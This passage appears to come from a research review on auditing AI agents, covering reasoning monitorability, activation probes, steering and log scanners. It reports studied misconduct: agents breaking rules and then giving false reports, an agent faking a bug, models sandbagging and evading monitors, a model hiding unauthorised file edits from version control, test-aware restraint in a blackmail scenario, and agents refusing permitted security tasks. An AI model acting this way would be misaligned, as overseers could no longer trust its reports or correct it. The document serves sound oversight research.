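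### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

A researcher can test monitorability directly by giving a reader the reasoning and asking what the model will do, or whether it is engaging in a particular behaviour. The test needs runs with and without the behaviour so that the researcher can also count false alarms.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split monitorability into two parts that a language model can score. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time did well on both when tested on difficult benchmarks.

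High scores on these measures don't establish faithfulness. Entry 4 of order 17 would score well on both even if the model refunds whatever employees ask it to. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a way for developers to track changes in a model, and say developers still need separate tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

### Reasoning a model cannot do without

The strongest evidence for reading stated reasoning comes from METR. Its researchers suspected that the usual hints were too easy. A model can use "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. The researchers created 131 hints of varying difficulty, some of which could be decoded only by doing a calculation or solving a riddle.

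To measure a clue's difficulty, they asked each model to decode it without reasoning first. They called the clue trivial if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 99%, and said it required reasoning if the probability was 1% or less. The three clues they had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

The researchers attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made a lucky guess unlikely, so a correct answer was good evidence that the model had used the clue.

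METR's strict standard of faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while its relaxed standard also accepts reasoning that includes every major step of decoding it. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The reasoning fails the strict standard because it cites an invented dream instead of the clue, but it meets the relaxed one because it includes all the arithmetic.

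The models often failed the strict standard, even with difficult clues. But among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it was not sure about those. OpenAI's o3 then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with clues and 96.2% of the runs without. Even when the clues were trivial, it detected about 99% on average.

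This is impressive, but the set-up helped the detector. METR acknowledges that the model could solve the problems in the runs without clues but not those in the runs with them. The detector may therefore have picked up on signs of struggling. The models also ignored most clues until the researchers firmly told them to use them, and that instruction may have made the models mention the clues more. Professional prompters spent 119 hours trying to get the models to hide their use of clues and failed with the difficult ones, but they did not retrain the models. METR ran the tests on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, which are well behind current models.

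The result also applies only to certain behaviours. METR expects that complex plans, such as covert sabotage, will usually show up in the reasoning, but says that simple behaviours, such as flattering a user or taking a job applicant's protected characteristics into account, may not. Deciding whether to refund €40 is also simple, and a model could easily do it without writing out any reasoning. The stated reason for that decision is therefore weaker evidence of why the model acted than the stated reason for a series of refunds spread over several accounts to avoid a limit.

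*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between *necessity*, where a model must write out its reasoning to succeed, and *propensity*, where it merely tends to. Most faithfulness tests don't separate the two. The difference matters because training could remove a habit without affecting the model's ability to do the task, but could not so easily remove text the model needs.

### Poker agents and their own rules

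Most of these tests use single questions. An agent also has to turn its reasoning into a decision and the decision into a tool call. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents play Texas Hold'em poker and looked for mismatches at each step.

Poker is useful because the right move depends on two numbers. A player's *equity* is the share of the pot it can expect to win on average. The *pot odds* are the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying:

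pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

In the main diagnostic, the agent had to write four labelled lines before each move: its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold (give up the hand) if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the bet). The agent then gave its move in a separate structured line, and the simulator carried out that move. Wang could check whether the decision followed from the numbers and the rule, and whether the move matched the decision. A program also estimated the true equity by simulating each hand 500 times.

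The moves almost always matched the decisions when Wang read each decision from its labelled line. Mismatches seemed far more common when he used a simple program to search ordinary text for phrases such as "should raise".

| Model | Mismatch, decision taken from free text | Mismatch, decision taken from labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
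| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4% |

The phrase-matching program caused most of the apparent mismatch between the moves players said they would make and the moves they made. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the program often picked the wrong one as the intended move. Anyone who scans agent logs for stated intentions could make the same mistake and report a model as inconsistent when it wasn't.

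However, the rates are low partly because the agent repeated its decision in a structured form moments after writing it. In a long coding run, dozens of tool calls may separate a stated intention from the action, and this experiment does not test whether the agent would still act on its intention after such a gap.

The step from reasoning to decision went wrong much more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the reference move in 62.1% of its 1,928 decisions with complete labels. Wang could classify 653 of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors and 466 of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

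| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Agent misapplied the rule it had just written | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so its rule required a raise. It called instead, and its recorded reason was that the hand was too marginal against several opponents. Haiku misapplied a rule like this in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%.

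Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and in 99.5% of those cases it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. Wang infers that the model wasn't bad at comparing numbers, since random mistakes would sometimes have been too bold. But raising is the boldest move, so if the rule called for a raise in most hands, nearly all misapplications would be cautious whatever caused them. Better evidence comes from a follow-up experiment, in which Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. But the instruction specifically mentioned raising, so it may have encouraged bolder play as well as stricter reasoning.

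Wang concludes that the gap lies between the reasoning and the decision, not between the decision and the action. This convincingly describes where the logic failed, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons were unfaithful, because an invalid argument can be an accurate account of why someone acted. Haiku wrote that it called because the hand was marginal, and that may well have been the reason. To find out, someone would have to remove that judgement from the text and see whether the model then raised. DeepSeek's labelled lines also came after separate native reasoning, so the experiment tested the account in its answer, not the reasoning before it.

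### Agents that search

A search agent alternates between reasoning, queries and retrieved documents, which gives researchers more places to compare the text with the actions. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used three measures:

- *Think-search* faithfulness is whether the query follows from a need for information in the reasoning just before it.
- *Information-think* faithfulness is whether the next piece of reasoning makes proper use of the documents.
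- *Think-answer* faithfulness is whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer.

A language model judged the first two. For the last, the researchers mainly checked whether the answer appeared in the preceding reasoning. These results are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Agent | Correct answers | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
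| Search-R1 | 43% | 82% | 56% | 77% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for its format | 44% | 83% | 24% | 12% |
| ReSearch | 41% | 81% | 59% | 91% |
| DeSA | 42% | 26% | 16% | 49% |

Zhou and colleagues write that all the agents scored highly on think-search faithfulness, but DeSA clearly didn't on these questions. The pattern for the other three resembles Wang's result. They usually searched for what they had said they needed, but their reasoning was weaker where they had to draw something from the results.

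The four agents gave almost the same share of correct answers, but their recorded reasoning was very different. An auditor therefore can't treat a correct answer as a sign that the recorded reasoning led to it. These measures also compare one text with another, so they don't test whether the reasoning led to the answer. A model might use a document without discussing it, or discuss it at length after settling on an answer.

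Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, use "faithful" in yet another sense. They call a reasoning step unfaithful if the evidence available to the agent at that point does not support it well enough. For a run with L steps, the unfaithfulness rate is the share of steps whose support falls below a threshold ε:

U = (1/L) × (number of steps with support below ε)

In their example, an agent identifies a book series correctly because a phrase in the question "reminds" it of one of the books, but it never checks this guess. A step like that can be unsupported and still be what produced the answer. Unsupported steps are a larger problem in agents than in single answers because an agent may save a guess in memory and rely on it later. If the refund agent noted without checking that a lamp had arrived last week, the note could accurately explain a later refund even though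 the refund was wrong.

Reasoning that shapes an action may not determine its details. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with images, considers a model regenerating a tool call from the same reasoning, and concludes that the reasoning does not determine the exact call. For example, an agent's reason for issuing a refund may not explain why it chose €40 rather than €35.

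Other researchers have found larger gaps between what models write and what they do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tracks cases where a model names a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden call anyway. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks inside models for decisions about tools that come before the visible reasoning.

### How training changes the text

Developers usually train agents by rewarding good results, which doesn't require the reasoning to be accurate. Small changes to the reward can greatly alter the reasoning text. In the HotpotQA table, an extra reward for producing output in the right format left Search-R1's accuracy about the same but cut its think-answer score from 77% to 12%. Zhou and colleagues read its transcripts and found that it often searched again without discussing the documents it had just received. It kept searching until it reached the turn limit and had to answer.

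The same researchers tried rewarding faithful reasoning directly. Across seven sets of questions, the average information-think score rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the faithfulness score reached 77%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the model had learned to earn the reward without reasoning better. Training on a faithfulness score may therefore produce text that the judge rates highly, which would make the score weaker evidence about the model.

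Rewards can also lead agents to take actions that serve no purpose. *FaithEyes* (2026) describes image-analysis agents that earn a bonus for answering correctly after using a tool, whether or not the tool helped. It cites an estimate that only about half of the runs with correct answers contain a tool call that captured the object in question. In these agents' logs, a zoom into an image might look like the step that produced the answer even though it contributed nothing.

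How much a model writes before a tool call also depends on its training. In *PRIOR* (2026), the researchers first trained models on example runs with different numbers of tool calls. The examples with the most calls contained much less reasoning before each call. When a log shows a call with no reasoning before it, the model may simply have been trained on examples like these.

Penalising bad reasoning during training is risky. METR notes research in which training against unwanted thoughts removed them from the text while the behaviour continued. If an auditor found no sign of a plan in such a model's reasoning, that would not be good evidence that the model had no plan.

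### Summaries and reasoning without words

Faithfulness tests are also harder to interpret when researchers can read only summaries of a model's reasoning, as with the GPT models in the Redwood replication. The GPT-5.6 models often followed incorrect hints but rarely acknowledged them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. The newer models may mention hints less, or the summaries may leave the mentions out, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. The post warns against comparing scores based on summaries with scores based on raw text.

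Some designs also let a model do more of its reasoning without producing text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* discusses models that reason in continuous internal states instead of words, which would limit monitoring even if training put no pressure on the text. Fortune (2026) reports concern about OpenAI's use of "looped" transformers in GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

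### Astra and the limits of the optimistic case

The most sceptical position is that stated reasoning should not count as an explanation at all. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in their models or data also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The paper objects to that assumption, and the hint tests support the objection.

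METR's results don't contradict this, since METR also advises against taking the reasoning at face value. The disagreement is mostly about how often dangerous behaviour will need written reasoning, which depends on the model as well as the task. A more capable model can do more without writing out its reasoning, so METR's explanation implies that monitoring will get worse as models improve, unless the tasks of concern get harder at the same pace.

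OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks.

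OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's account. It also says the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flagging process relied on stated reasoning, some of that drop could be because the reasoning became less revealing.

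*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the more detailed system card that reports decreases in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations. These evaluations include conditions where nobody encourages the model to hide anything, so the decline is harder to dismiss as a product of adversarial tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI still aims to preserve monitoring of the model's reasoning, but it concludes that auditors also need methods that do not depend on that reasoning.

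### Interpreting stated and missing reasons

If an agent states a reason before it acts, an auditor can infer that the model had already produced that idea and that the idea could have influenced the action. How much more the auditor can infer depends on whether the model would have written the same text anyway. It might have done so with the sentence in entry 4 about the 30-day limit.

A specific and unusual plan is much better evidence. If the model writes that it will enter a delivery date of 20 days ago, and its next call contains that false date, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The auditor still doesn't know why the model wanted to issue the refund, but can be fairly confident that it didn't enter the false date by accident. The auditor should read the passage to the end, because models also describe options they then reject. They should also check that the text is the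 model's own and not a summary.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor didn't affect the action, especially if the model could have used it without much thought. To find out whether the employee's job title affected the refund, the shop would have to rerun the agent with different titles. If the log contains no reasoning, the auditor has to establish whether the model wrote any, for example from the token count, before drawing conclusions from its absence.

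Finding no sign of a complicated plan in the reasoning is more informative, provided that the raw reasoning is available and somebody has measured how often a reader misses such plans. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a run involved one. If a detector with METR's error rates finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.08%. If the detector caught only half of such plans, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance would fall only to about 5.5%. The auditor therefore needs a detection rate for the model that produced the log, and a rate measured on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be too high for Astra.

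## Can a model's internal activity show what the transcript leaves out?

A model can act on something it never writes down, either in its stated reasoning or in its final report. But it computes every word it produces, and anyone who runs the model can record that computation. Researchers use these recordings to predict what an agent is about to do and to interpret what it has done.

### Activations and probes

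A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, it keeps a long list of numbers that each layer updates. The list at a given layer is an *activation*. The final activation determines the next token, while earlier ones hold intermediate results that may never appear in the text.

Harnesses do not normally save activations, but an auditor who has the model's parameters can sometimes recreate them by feeding a saved transcript back through the model. This works because activations depend only on the parameters and the text so far. The transcript has to include the full prompt and the raw reasoning, because missing text changes every activation after it.

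A *linear probe* turns an activation into a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), and b is a constant. To predict forbidden refunds, researchers would record activations from many runs, label each run by whether the agent went on to issue one, and choose w and b to separate the two groups. They would then test the probe on new runs. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case with the behaviour than to a random case without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

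High probe accuracy means that the activation contains information correlated with the behaviour, but the model may not have used that information. If managers make most of the late refund requests, a probe could predict forbidden refunds by detecting the word "manager", even if the agent refunds anyone who asks.

Changing a model's activation is a stronger test than only reading it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, its activation had a strong component associated with "soccer". When the researchers swapped this for the "rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby", so the component affects the answer. Large changes can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways, so researchers need to compare the results with those of random changes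 of the same size.

### Tasks that differ in one fact

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, used probes and interventions on agents that break rules. Their benchmark has 24 task templates, covering areas such as data exports, backups and access rights. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, which determines whether a critical action is allowed. The tools are simulated, and the agents run on four open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b.

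In one run, the user wanted Muse to bring a cloud bill below $5,000 a month. Muse looked up a computer cluster and learned that another team had reserved it and nobody was allowed to stop it. Muse stopped it anyway, then asked for permission as if the cluster were still running. The owner refused. Muse mentioned the refusal in its final report and wrote as if it had never stopped the cluster.

The simulated environment labelled unauthorised actions automatically. Qwen3.8 labelled the reports by comparing each one with the environment's log and classifying it as candid, omitting the action or misrepresenting it. Judged against two sets of reference labels, 89% to 91% of the reports it labelled false were false, and it identified 86% to 87% of the false reports.

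After reading the decisive fact, the agents broke the rule in 2% to 13% of runs, depending on the model. Reports on these violations were false 71% of the time for Muse, 46% for Qwen, 7% for gpt-oss and 5% for Gemma.

Asking for permission after acting was a warning sign of a false report. In 1,081 violations by Muse, Gemma and gpt-oss, the model gave a false report in 70% of those with a late request, compared with 8% of the rest. This gap exaggerates the link, because Muse makes late requests far more often than the other two and misreports about 70% of its violations whether or not it makes one. Among runs of the same model and task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when there was a late request. An auditor can check for this sign without activations, because a complete action log shows whether the request came after the action.

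### Forecasts from activations and from text

The researchers compared their probes with two methods that use only text. One was a classifier trained on labelled runs, and the other was Qwen3.8, which read the history and stated reasoning without special training. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Forecast | Probe | Trained text classifier | Qwen3.8 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
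| Violation, after the reasoning but before the tool call | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| The same, compared only with authorised uses of the same action | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| False report, no pressure to hide anything | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The probe has a small lead in the first row, but its score of 0.58 is not much better than guessing. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.66. Once the agent had written its reasoning, both text methods did about as well as the probe. An auditor who has the raw reasoning would therefore gain little accuracy from a probe of this kind, although the probe takes much less compute to run on every action.

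The last row gives the strongest evidence for activations. The probe beat Qwen3.8 there, as the researchers had predicted, but its lead over the trained classifier could be chance. A probe that combined several layers did beat the classifier, by 0.88 to 0.79, on three of the models, but that comparison was not preregistered and included only 32 false reports. Qwen3.8 also reached its reasoning limit on more than a third of the reports and had to answer anyway, so a reader with a higher limit might have done better.

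The forecasts of false reports worked mainly after a late permission request. For other false reports the AUROC was 0.56.

### What the interventions changed

Fayyazi and colleagues found a steering direction by generating several continuations from the same point in a run and separating those that broke the rule from those that did not. They subtracted the average activation of the rule-breaking continuations from the average of the others, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote its next turn. Because both groups start from the same text, the difference is less likely to reflect the topic of the task.

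Steering only when the probe raised an alarm reduced Gemma's violations on that turn from 41% to 5.5%. But 70% of the violations prevented on that turn happened within the next six turns. Applying the same check to every action worked better, cutting violations over the whole run from 68% to 15% for Gemma, 41% to 5% for Qwen, 38% to 17% for Muse and 77% to 63% for gpt-oss.

This is fairly good evidence that activations along this direction influence the violation, but the control was weak. On Gemma, a random change of the same size made every turn unusable, so the researchers could not tell whether an unrelated change that left the turns usable would also have reduced violations.

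Repeated false alarms also blocked some legitimate work. The researchers fixed this by steering the model on the first alarm and sending later ones to an approver before the action ran. Gemma's violation rate fell from 70% to 9%, and it still completed all its authorised tasks. The approver applied the scenario's own permission rule, so part of this gain came from having a reliable supervisor. Across three of the models, the share of runs with a violation followed by a false report fell from 9.6% to 1.1%, mostly because there were fewer violations to misreport.

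The tests on false reports are more informative about causes. Steering Muse towards honest continuations reduced false reports after a late permission request from 71% to 44%, while steering in a random direction left them at 69%. Steering against the direction that the probe used did not reduce false reports, and at the strongest setting they rose from 73% to 84%. The honest-continuation and probe directions were almost perpendicular, as were the directions of two versions of the probe trained on different parts of the data. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a probe's direction caused the model to misreport, however well the probe predicts misreporting.

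Honest steering had limits too. It produced longer and sometimes garbled reports, and it didn't help in runs where false reports took other forms.

### Closing prompts that backfire

The same study tested whether a different request for the final report would make it more honest. The researchers froze each run just before the report, added one user message and generated the report again. The messages included:

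- a neutral request for the report
- a generic reminder to check the report against the actions actually executed
- the true activity log, followed by the neutral request
- a transparency instruction not to claim anything the record did not support, and to disclose failures and missing permission
- an "evidence contract", a form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action

The generic reminder increased false reports. The paper gives no rate for it, so the effect could be small. A careful user might add such a reminder, but there is no reason here to assume it helps. Supplying the true log reduced the rate of false reports after a late permission request only from 80% to 71%, which suggests that forgetting what happened was not the main problem.

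The instruction and the form had very different effects on different models. These are the shares of false reports after a late permission request:

| Closing prompt | Muse | Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76% | 84% | 68% |
| Transparency instruction | 34% | 75% | 77% |
| Evidence contract | 30% | 63% | 73% |

Across a wider set of gpt-oss violations, the form raised the share of false reports from 16% to 42%. In one run, gpt-oss used a colleague's personal access token. Its neutral report left this out, but when it had to fill in the form's limitations field, it falsely wrote that no step had encountered a policy violation.

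Fayyazi and colleagues suggest that the form helps models whose activations contain the decisive fact. A separate probe could recover that fact in 94% of Muse's violations but only 3% of gpt-oss's, and across the four models, the form helped more where the probe recovered the fact more often. However, gpt-oss wrote about authorisation in 91% of its violations, so its activations may have encoded the fact in a way the probe missed. The probe results therefore don't establish that Muse lied while gpt-oss didn't know. The researchers call all these false reports knowing lies because the facts were in the agent's context, but that is weaker evidence than showing that the model used them.

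### Words the model does not write

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find. Gurnee and colleagues use a method called the Jacobian lens, which needs no labels. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they measure how small changes in the activation affect the final layer, and average this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The lens then ranks the model's whole vocabulary:

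lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's own table for converting final activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The researchers applied the lens to transcripts from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, after failing to find a bug, the agent decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" ranked highly when the agent changed course, and "fake" ranked highly on the verb "add", before the agent had written anything about deception. In another, the agent replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling the user, and "secret" appeared just after the wrong output arrived.

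These words are suggestive, but someone has to interpret them. In the first case, "fake" seems to refer to the bug the agent invented, while in a different test it seems to mean that the agent recognised the situation as artificial. The lens lists words without showing how they relate to each other or to the action.

An intervention can help settle such questions. In that second test, Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the components for about thirty words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test therefore contributed to its restraint, although it still declined in most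 runs.

A readout can look clean even when something is wrong. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also found that practised, automatic computations can bypass the representations the lens reads.

### Internal evidence in a system card

Developers have started using this kind of evidence in their own investigations. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internal activity during runs in which it covered up wrongdoing. According to kenhuangus, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control system so that the edits would not appear in its history. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found internal features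 related to concealment and avoiding suspicion.

A feature here is a direction in the activations that a program finds without labels. People or models then name it based on the text that activates it, so the name is an interpretation. hugobowne's summary of the card in *White-Box Interpretability* describes a feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature responded to words such as "dishonest", which an auditor could have read in the transcript.

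Internal evidence adds more when the text contains no hint. jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview* quotes the card as finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

### From a benchmark to an audit

Most auditors could not repeat this work on a hosted model, because they don't have its parameters. As a workaround, Fayyazi and colleagues fed transcripts from four closed models to Qwen3.8 and applied a probe to Qwen's activations. The probe separated forbidden actions from allowed ones with an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

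Probes also work less well in situations they weren't trained on. When the researchers left one kind of rule out of the training data and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on every kind. It was only 0.64 when the omitted rules were about budgets and service limits. On a benchmark where attackers plant instructions in tool results, the original probe flagged only 7% to 9% of the actions that followed those instructions. The agents apparently took the planted text for the user's request, so nothing looked unauthorised. After retraining on 29 of the new tasks, the probe flagged 88% to 89%. None of the models had been trained to evade the probe.

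The labels are another weakness because they come from logs. If a harness drops a tool call or records a false result, the probe is trained on a wrong label. Labels can also be wrong when the log is complete. In one set of unsteered runs in this study, an audit found that 10 of the 14 reports labelled candid were mislabelled. Qwen3.8 tended to miss reports that mentioned a refused request but hid that the action had already happened.

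Finally, when a behaviour is rare, most of a probe's alarms are false. Suppose a refund agent issues 100,000 refunds, of which 100 are unauthorised. A probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones, which is within the range the study reports for violations. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. If 13% of the refunds were unauthorised, as with Gemma's violations in the benchmark, 57% of the alarms would be correct. The cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, according to kenhuangus. At that rate, the 100,000 refunds would include at most one case, and the probe would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

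## How accurately do people and language models read agent logs?

A complete and accurate transcript can still lead to a wrong conclusion if someone misreads it. Some transcripts AISI collects are as long as a novel, so evaluators increasingly use language models to read them. The models' error rates limit what anyone can conclude from a log read this way.

### What final scores hide

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should trust an agent's test score without examining the logs behind it. A score can be too high because the agent took a shortcut. On SWE-bench, some agents found the finished bug fix in the project's saved history. A score can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, and evaluators underestimated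 Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

Even an accurate score may not predict how useful or safe an agent is. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. In other evaluations, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Most of these examples come from evaluators who were looking for problems, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

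Kirgis and colleagues' case study uses τ-bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles an airline's customer service and another model plays the customer. The usual measure, pass^5, is the chance that an agent solves a task in all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only 33%.

The researchers examined logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving out these tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

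Most of that rise comes from removing tasks that the models almost always failed. The two averages imply that the models scored about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, and dropping half of a test where scores are that low nearly doubles the average. Removing the tasks is reasonable if they really are broken. But the researchers began with tasks that agents almost always failed, and they told their helper models to ignore any run that had passed. They could therefore have missed tasks where the grader accepts wrong answers, in which case 40.0% is too high.

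On 13 of the remaining tasks, in which the customer presses the agent to break the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. A language model judged whether the agent gave in, and the paper gives no error rate for those judgements.

### Can models do the reading?

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading agent logs. The first is that evaluators should just build better benchmarks. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that only results matter. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut that works in the test may not work there. The third is that the logs run to millions of words, so a language model has to read them, and that model makes mistakes and costs money. They reply that looking for one specified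 behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and cheaper than running more tests.

Their data give some support to this last objection. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to identify the flawed tasks, and a team at Amazon had already done so by hand. The table compares all three with Kirgis and colleagues' manual labels.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Flawed tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, out of 25 |
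|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The models missed very little but flagged a third to a half of the sound tasks. Requiring them to agree would not have solved this, because at least six of the 29 tasks that both flagged were sound. A person still had to check the flagged tasks, and GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50, so it saved little work.

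### Building a scanner

A *scanner* is any automated method for finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from AISI and several other organisations, explains how to build one. Its example concerns agents that scored surprisingly badly on security exercises.

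1. *Define the purpose.* The researchers wanted to know whether the low scores reflected a lack of skill.
2. *Prepare the logs.* They removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. *Explore the logs.* They read a sample and found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase them differently.
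4. *Refine the question.* "Why did the agents fail?" became "Did they fail because they refused?", with a list of signs to look for.
5. *Develop the scanner.* A language model read each transcript and chose between no refusal, a partial refusal, an indirect refusal and a complete refusal.
6. *Validate it.* A researcher labelled a sample by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's.
7. *Use the results.* Evaluators can rerun the refused tasks, for example, or test whether refusals predict failure.

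Dubois and colleagues recommend that the scanner explain its verdict before giving it and cite the relevant passage. The people who label the sample should not see the scanner's answers. They should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because checking only flagged transcripts can't show which cases the scanner missed.

The refusal scanner had a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples for whether the agent had refused. This score needs some caution because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the score to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also widened their definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the results, then tested the new version on the same samples. A fair test would have used new transcripts. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and the guide lists the effect of transcript length on scanners as an open question.

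AISI's earlier analysis of 6,390 transcripts shows that evaluators can learn a lot from simple counts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The agent typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The evaluators could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it refused.

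UK AISI's published accounts differ on which models refused. The short summary attributes the 10% refusal rate and the 30% rate of policy flags to two different agents. The fuller write-up attributes both to one model, and reports a 30% refusal rate for the model with the 800-message transcripts.

The finding that several agents often declared a task unsolvable is less certain. It comes from GPT-4.1's reading of failed attempts at ten tasks, and AISI only spot-checked the verdicts, so their error rate is unknown. AISI found that GPT-4.1 was more reliable when it read one message at a time instead of a whole transcript. Asking one question about 90 transcripts cost about £30. At that price, asking it about all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100.

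### Finding the step that failed

Finding the exact step where a run went wrong is harder. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four experts marked 841 errors in 148 runs, some from GAIA, a set of research questions, and the rest from SWE-bench. They recorded each error's location and assigned it one of more than 20 types, such as a badly formatted tool call or an invented result. Marking each run took a person 30 to 40 minutes.

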